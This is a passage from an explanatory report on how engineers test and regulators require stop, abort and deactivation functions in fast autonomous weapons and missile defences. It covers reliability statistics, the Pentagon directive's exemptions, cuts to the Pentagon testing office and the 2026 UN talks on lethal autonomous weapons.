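Engineers have to vary the tracks, the noise and the timing of the halt in those runs, because repeating one engagement 2,995 times adds no evidence if the program always responds to the same input in the same way. The results also depend on how realistic the simulator is. If its designers have underestimated how much plasma weakens a radio signal, the abort may succeed in every simulation but fail in flight because the signal never arrives. Engineers can check the simulator against a few real flights, but mainly for the conditions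 those flights covered.

### Adding faults on purpose

A stop function has to work even when other parts of the system have failed, so engineers test it by causing failures deliberately, a method called *fault injection*. They might cut a cable, freeze a processor, change a bit in its memory or send it old data. For Knight Capital's trading system, a useful test would have been to leave the old software on one of the eight servers and check whether anything stopped the orders.

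Engineers can often test each fault on their list separately, but combinations soon become too numerous to test in full. A system with 50 parts that can each fail in one way has 50 single faults, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Engineers can test a random sample of the pairs instead. If the stop function worked in all 299 pairs they tried, they could be 95% confident that it would work in at least 99% of the pairs on the list. This result doesn't cover unlisted faults, and the engineers may have left out a fault that would make the stop function fail.

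### Crews and checks before a mission

Simulated halts often leave out the two slowest steps, noticing a problem and deciding to stop. A live rehearsal can include them by showing a crew a false track among real or simulated attackers. If the crew halts correctly in all of 59 such cases, there is 95% confidence that it does so at least 95% of the time under those conditions. But if every drill contains a false track, the crew will learn to expect one. Putting a false track in only one of every 20 engagements would be more realistic, but reaching 59 cases would then take 1,180 engagements.

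Combining the results of several crews is quicker, but the average can hide a crew that performs badly. If nine crews always halt correctly and the tenth never does, the average is 90%, though no crew has that success rate. Crews who know they are being watched may also behave differently from a tired crew on a night shift. A rehearsal is therefore better at showing that a crew cannot halt in time than at showing that it will.

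Testing the design cannot show that a particular unit still works. A halt is rarely needed, so a fault in it can stay hidden. If such a fault appeared about once in 1,000 days and the crew tested the halt every 30 days, the fault would go unnoticed for about 15 days on average, and the halt would be broken 1.5% of the time. To keep that share below 0.1%, the crew would have to test the halt at least every two days.

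The range standard requires software to check its data, critical memory, and input and output channels before it enters flight mode, and not to enter that mode if any check fails. The software also checks itself during flight, but it must abandon a check if a safety-critical event begins, so that the check does not delay a termination. These checks cannot confirm that the explosives will destroy the vehicle, so confirming that still depends on the earlier tests and analysis.

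### Why learned components are harder to test

The range standard requires clear pass and fail criteria for each software requirement. An item counts as "completely specified" if its designers have defined the output for every combination of inputs and internal states. Nobody can list all these outputs for a neural network that recognises targets, because there are too many possible inputs. The number of possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits.

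Engineers can still measure how often the network is wrong on a set of test cases, but the result applies only to similar cases. Suppose a network mistakes 0.1% of undamaged aircraft and 20% of damaged aircraft for missiles. If one aircraft in 1,000 is damaged, as might happen in peacetime, the network mistakes about 0.12% of all aircraft for missiles. If one in 20 is damaged during a war, the rate is about 1.1%, nine times as high, although the network has not changed. If the test data included no damaged aircraft, the engineers would not know about the problem.

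The average is even less informative when an enemy can exploit rare failures. If a network fails on one kind of decoy in 1,000, random tests will usually make it look reliable, but an enemy who discovers that decoy can use it every time. The Department of Defense directive therefore calls for realistic tests against enemies who adapt, and analysis of unanticipated behaviour.

Updates also make testing harder, because retraining can correct one mistake and introduce others. The directive requires testers to check that changes have not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools whenever feasible. They must also identify any new operating states and test those separately, and confirm that AI systems can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". These aims are compatible if a computer can do the retesting, since it could run the 2,995 simulated engagements overnight, but a crew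 could not complete 59 realistic drills for a network that changed every week.

The proof of a separate monitor remains valid after an update to the network, but engineers still have to test the connection between the two and check that operators can still recognise the new version's mistakes.

### Testing for false halts

A stop function can also fail by stopping something it should not. This risk is more acceptable on a test range than in missile defence. The range standard allows designs in which a single fault could end a flight by mistake, if that would not endanger people or property and the vehicle's owner formally accepts the risk to the mission.

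Suppose that during a war an air defence system, whose interceptors always hit, fires at 500 real missiles and five friendly jets. Each missile would kill 50 people if it got through, and each jet has a crew of two. A monitor that blocks 90% of the mistaken shots saves nine lives on average. If it also blocks more than 0.036% of the justified shots (9/25,000), it causes more deaths than it prevents.

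Testing for false halts therefore takes many more trials than testing for missed ones. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor blocks at least 90% of mistaken shots, engineers need 29 successes in a row. To show that it wrongly blocks no more than 0.036% of justified shots, they need about 8,300 trials without a false halt. If the five mistaken targets were airliners, each with 300 people aboard, the monitor would save 1,350 lives. Engineers could then allow it to wrongly block up to 5.4% of justified shots, and showing that it stays within that limit would take only 54 trials without a false halt.

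False halts also lead people to switch the monitor off, as the developers of the F-16's ground collision avoidance system feared. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time when it is on, but is switched off 10% of the time, prevents only about 90% of the accidents it was built to prevent.

Engineers could measure a defence's false halts safely by running its monitor in *shadow mode*, where it records what it would have blocked but is not connected to the firing circuit. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor would raise fewer than one false halt per 1,000 hours, they would need about 3,000 hours without one, or 125 days of continuous running. In peacetime, most of those hours would contain no attack, so engineers would have to add simulated missiles to learn whether the monitor blocks justified shots.

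### Who checks the tests?

This arithmetic is misleading if testers choose easy trials. Program managers have a reason to prefer them, since a failed test can delay or end their program. Congress created the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 as an independent check. The office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. Under the directive on autonomous weapons, it sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for the programs it oversees and judges whether the results give enough confidence.

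In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put its previous staff at 94. Hegseth's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said some of the office's work was redundant or not required by law and hindered getting the best systems to troops quickly. He also ended the office's contractor support and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

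Critics objected to the loss of independence as well as staff. Former senior defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts might speed up fielding but warned that they risked removing critical oversight. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cuts save. That may be true, but it is hard to establish in advance. The Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis after the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, so it would take more than five repairs of that size each year to cancel the savings, though this comparison doesn't count the people such faults could kill.

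Better evidence comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), in which Congress's audit agency reviewed the changes. It found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Lawmakers quoted further findings in an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30 and programs under oversight from 265 to 173, which raised the load from about two programs per post to nearly six. For roughly two months, staff had also lacked access to the central store of test data, which a contractor managed.

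The office oversees fewer programs, but the directive still requires testing of autonomous weapons that it does not oversee. The armed service that wants the weapon may then be judging its own results. GAO also raised concerns that services might be using rapid prototyping to avoid some testing requirements. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on the main route for rapid prototyping.

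The lawmakers asked Hegseth whether the office still had enough expertise in missile defence and other fields. They also objected that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Outsiders have few other ways to learn about faults in systems such as Aegis.

The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. But the draft defence bill that would create a repository of near misses would also give the office a new duty, ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions.

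### When does a system need another review?

The Pentagon has also tried to reduce repeated reviews, at least for defences against drones. Hegseth issued new instructions in autumn 2026 and a corrected version dated 5 November. According to the Pentagon's announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the armed services will not repeat a weapons-safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". Officials may also give temporary or conditional approval if tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.

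The instructions respond to a rise in unauthorised drone flights over American bases. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. According to the announcement, the policy did not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members.

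Hegseth has a point about delay. If a defence would save two lives a month, holding it back for a six-month review would lead to 12 deaths. The review is still worth doing if it has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would kill 300 people, because it would then save 15 lives on average. But if another service has already done the same review of the same system, a second one is much less likely to find anything new.

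Much therefore depends on what counts as a material change. A system with a retrained network may look the same, with the same radar and launcher, but make different mistakes. If an unchanged system is moved from a remote desert base to one beside an airport, an ambiguous object is far more likely to be harmless. Under the new policy, the services repeat the review only after somebody recognises that such a change creates a new risk, even though it might take the review to find that risk. The policy covers only defences against drones, but the same rule would be riskier for a defence against hypersonic missiles, because the crew has less time to catch a problem the review missed.

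## What do laws and military rules require?

Reviewers can check a stop function only against a written requirement. Governments have written several rules about stopping weapons, some binding and some voluntary. Most describe what people should be able to stop but don't specify how quickly or reliably the stop function must work.

### The legal duty to call off an attack

The most direct rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The treaty defines attacks to include defensive violence against an enemy, so the rule also covers a ship firing at a suspected missile. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty to cancel or suspend such attacks, where feasible,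 as customary law, which binds every state.

The words "apparent" and "feasible" matter a great deal at hypersonic speed. If the crew facing the low missile learns before launch that the object is an airliner, they must hold fire. If they learn this only after launching an interceptor that nobody can abort, cancelling is no longer feasible, and they have probably not broken this rule.

The duty applies to the people running the attack and does not expressly require engineers to build a way to stop it. Another rule in the same treaty, which requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons, could support a stronger legal argument for building one. If a navy had two equally effective interceptors and only one could be aborted, that rule would favour the one that could.

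This body of law mainly protects civilians and others who are not fighting. It would have given little protection to the crews of the Tornado and the F/A-18, whose own side shot them down.

### Finish on time, stop or ask

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons aims to prevent attacks on anything that commanders did not mean to hit, including friendly jets and airliners. If a weapon cannot keep an engagement within its intended limits, the Pentagon requires it to end the engagement or request operator input before continuing. This rule also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so it probably covers a hypersonic missile flying to a target that people chose.

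Suppose a fault carries a glider outside its permitted area at 1,800 m/s. It would travel another 54 km during a 30-second wait for an operator's instructions, and without a working link it could not contact the operator at all. Its designers would therefore need to give it an automatic way to end the flight. Interceptors that destroy themselves after a set time meet the duty in the same way.

The duty takes effect when a weapon exceeds a limit, but a weapon can attack the wrong target without exceeding one. In the earlier example, an interceptor needed about 24 seconds to reach an airliner that the software had mistaken for a missile. If it hit the airliner within the permitted area and time, it would have met every limit it could check. That would still be contrary to the directive's purpose, since no commander intends to hit an airliner, but a weapon can check its behaviour only against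 intentions that people have turned into measurable limits.

Two other provisions concern deactivation. The controls must give trained operators "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate the system's functions. A switch that took 30 seconds to work could meet this requirement. The Pentagon's AI principles cover deactivating a system that demonstrates unintended behaviour, but in a 13-second engagement the system may not clearly show such behaviour until it hits the wrong target.

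### The exemption for fast defences

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before fielding. Among other things, they verify that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that operators have clear procedures for deactivating the system.

The directive exempts certain defences from this review. An exempt defence must be operator-supervised, target objects rather than people, and provide "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks". (A saturation attack uses so many missiles that they could overwhelm the defence.) It may protect staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles. A separate exemption covers supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A hypersonic missile attack on a warship closely fits the directive's description of an attack.

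A weapon that acts too fast for a person to intervene may not count as supervised, because supervision requires that operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The exemption for supervised weapons therefore covers the attacks that leave the least time to respond, but only if a person still has time to step in.

That condition can plausibly be met against the glider but is hard to meet against the low missile, where the crew can prevent a mistaken launch only if the evidence appears within half a second. On a strict reading, a defence that leaves so little time to intervene is an ordinary autonomous weapon when it fires automatically, and it needs the senior review.

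A defender of the exemption could reply that the definition tolerates some damage, and that an operator who is too late to stop the first mistaken shot may still stop the second, as someone could have done on the Gettysburg. This reading is fair for a long attack with many shots, but one interceptor can kill 300 people on an airliner. The directive doesn't define "unacceptable". It does require the Pentagon's purchasing rules to make officials document any decision that a weapon is exempt, so there is at least a record to challenge.

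The exemption removes only the senior review. The duty to stop or ask, the legal review and the testing still apply, although the Pentagon's testing office has since lost most of its staff. The exemption probably doesn't cover interceptors in orbit, because destroying an intercontinental missile over Asia to protect American cities is hard to describe as local defence. An orbital interceptor that fired without human approval would therefore need the senior review.

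For an exempt ship defence, the greater risk comes from later changes. A weapon that went through the senior review must go through it again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, targets or operating environment. Engineers who change an exempt defence still have to test the changes, but no senior official has to reconsider whether a crew can intervene in time. A navy could therefore install faster software and interceptors in small steps until the crew nominally supervised the system but could no longer intervene in time.

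The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for other autonomous weapons when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause covers the review but not the duty to stop or ask. Congress must now receive notice of every waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### American rules in revision

In June 2026, White House memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed by late September, and no replacement appears to be public. The Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, because the law requires it only to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of a change and explain the reasons.

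Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions should be updated rather than overhauled. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon matters most for stopping a weapon. If the update kept the exemption but dropped the requirement that operators be able to end an engagement in time, a defence too fast for anyone to stop would clearly qualify for it.

The April 2026 targeting doctrine raises the same problem, because the human monitoring it describes counts as supervision under the directive only if the person watching can also stop the engagement.

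The Pentagon is trying to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered officials to prepare for a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. He also told them to try a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The directive applies regardless of how the Pentagon buys a weapon, and it counts a prototype as fielded once troops have it for operational use.

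Congress could turn some of these policies into law. The Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 includes clauses on termination and fail-safe design, as well as the repository of failures and near misses. A law would bind the Pentagon more firmly than a directive, which its own leaders can rewrite. Section 917 of the draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, so the organisation that wanted a weapon might also evaluate it. The National Law Review noted in October that only the Senate's version contained this section and that Congress had not yet settled the final bill.

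### What the UN draft said about deactivation

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has the most specific wording on stopping these weapons. Under it, states should ensure that the weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner", or contain mechanisms that automatically destroy, deactivate or neutralise them, or both.

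Almost every part of that clause is open to interpretation. "Should" makes it a recommendation. "Timely" could mean within a minute for a drone that circles for an hour, but the engagement with the low missile lasts less than a quarter of that minute. Because either kind of mechanism is enough, an interceptor that destroys itself a minute after launch would satisfy the clause and could still hit the airliner after 24 seconds. The draft also defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components, so a state might shut down a battery while its missiles were still flying and claim to have deactivated the weapon.

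Some of this flexibility has a good technical reason. The plasma around a glider may block commands, so an onboard mechanism may be the only way to stop it.

The draft also says states should set limits in advance on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. States should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning in real time, without a person's involvement. That would constrain the last vehicle on Roesler's hypersonic roadmap, which learns from the experience of other strike vehicles.

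Unlike the American directive, the UN talks have not treated fast defences separately. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the experts' talks, their chair said that whether the agreed definition covers a system depends on what the system can do, according to a United Nations transcript. He added that the group had not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose. On that reading, a Patriot battery would count because it has an automatic mode, even if its crew preferred the semiautomatic one. It would also count if people had chosen a category of targets, such as anything approaching faster than 1.5 km/s, and left the computer to pick the object.

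### Did the clause survive?

Public accounts of the final negotiations do not show whether the deactivation clause survived. The December draft listed five measures for keeping weapons under human control, and deactivation was the fourth. By July the list had four measures, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). On the last day, Türkiye's delegate referred to the fourth measure as the one on mission parameters, so the negotiators had moved the deactivation clause, merged it with another or dropped it.

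Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not include deactivation in its list of what the final version lost. That is slight evidence that the clause survived in some form, but a clause dropped before July might not appear in an account of last-minute changes. The wording of the adopted report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, would settle the point.

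The deletions that Human Rights Watch does list would weaken any stop clause. The final version dropped the July draft's requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, along with its references to design and development. A duty that applies only to using a weapon comes too late to ensure that the weapon can be stopped, because engineers have to build the receiver, the separate circuit and the explosives long before anyone uses it.

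Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for these changes. Austria's delegate gave a similar account the following week without naming anyone, saying that a few delegations had proposed partly fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

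### The November 2026 conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. They finished early on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference gave no one a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

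Support for negotiating an instrument had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, a small majority. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

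The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules, according to Reuters reporting in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports, citing the Guardian, that Russia obstructed the talks by dragging them out.

Russia's delegate had said in September that Russia considers existing international law fully applicable to weapons with AI and sees no convincing case for further restrictions. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. The American government does not support a ban either, and argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.

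The argument that existing law is enough is weak on halting attacks, because the duty to call off an attack depends on what is feasible, and a state largely determines that when it designs the weapon. If the state leaves out an abort function, the law requires less of its crews. A treaty could prevent this by requiring weapons to be designed with a working abort function. The United States may well be right about accuracy, but a more accurate weapon can also have an off switch.

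Austria, one of seven countries that proposed formal negotiations, argued in September that another round of discussion would settle nothing and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The Red Cross said after the conference that states had missed an opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

The Red Cross proposals would allow an autonomous defence against hypersonic missiles. In its August paper, the ICRC recommended limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and gave missiles as its first example. A missile is much less likely than a bus carrying soldiers to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. The limit reduces the risk of hitting a target that has become civilian, but not the risk that software will mistake an airliner for a missile.

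Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia called that approach counterproductive. A separate treaty could move faster because no single opponent could block it, but it would not bind countries that stayed out. If the United States, Russia and China were among them, the treaty would not cover most of the hypersonic weapons it was meant to control.

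### NATO, Britain and China

NATO's 2021 principles for AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, in nearly the same words as the Pentagon's. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department issued in November 2023, calls for the same ability. A year later, the Congressional Research Service counted 58 states that supported the declaration, including Britain. Britain's own policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement could mean setting limits beforehand, so the requirement does not by itself guarantee a way to stop the weapon.

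China's definitions give termination a larger role. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody can terminate the device once it has started. A ban based on that list would not cover any weapon with an off switch, however slow the switch. In 2022, China added a category of acceptable autonomous weapons, which people must be able to suspend at any time.

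Taken literally, "at any time" is a stricter standard than anything in the American or UN texts. Once launched, a self-guided interceptor without an abort would fail to meet it, and so would a hypersonic missile that its owner could not destroy in flight. There is little public evidence that China applies the standard to its own missiles. At the September meeting, the Chinese and British delegates both called for a new mandate that could win broad agreement, and neither mentioned deactivation.

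### A time, a reliability level or a test

The American test-range standard shows that officials can write a measurable requirement for a stop function.

| Rule | What people must be able to stop | Force | Time or reliability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | An attack on a target that is apparently not military | Binding on its members | None |
| Pentagon directive | An engagement that cannot stay within its limits | Department policy | None in the directive |
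| UN draft, December 2025 | The weapon, by command or automatically | Recommendation in a draft | "Timely" |
| NATO principles and 2023 declaration | A system showing unintended behaviour | Voluntary | None |
| China's 2022 paper | An acceptable autonomous weapon | Negotiating position | "At any time" |
| American test-range standard | A dangerous test flight | Required where the range's safety office decides | 99.9% reliability, with 95% confidence |

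The Pentagon may have unpublished figures. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum risk and reliability thresholds for autonomous functions. But a threshold for how often a weapon identifies targets correctly would not establish how often its crew could stop a mistake. The directive also requires realistic testing but does not specify a test for halting the weapon.

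Governments have some good reasons to avoid a single time limit. Half a second might be too slow for a gun and needlessly strict for a drone. A published limit could also help an enemy work out how long it has to jam a command, or how late it can imitate a friendly aircraft and still make the crew hold fire.

A rule could avoid both problems by setting a method instead of a number. Each state would calculate the last useful moment to halt a weapon in its most demanding permitted use, then show through realistic trials that a halt arrives before then, to a standard such as 99% reliability with 95% confidence. That standard would require 299 trials without a failure, most of which could be simulated. Where crews could not halt the weapon in time, the state would have to rely on an automatic monitor or forbid that use. The timings could stay secret as long as someone independent of the programme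 checked them.

Other countries could not easily verify the trial results, because they would have no access to the software or the crews. They could not verify a promise of "timely" deactivation either, but a state that had to run the trials would at least find out whether it could halt its own system fast enough.
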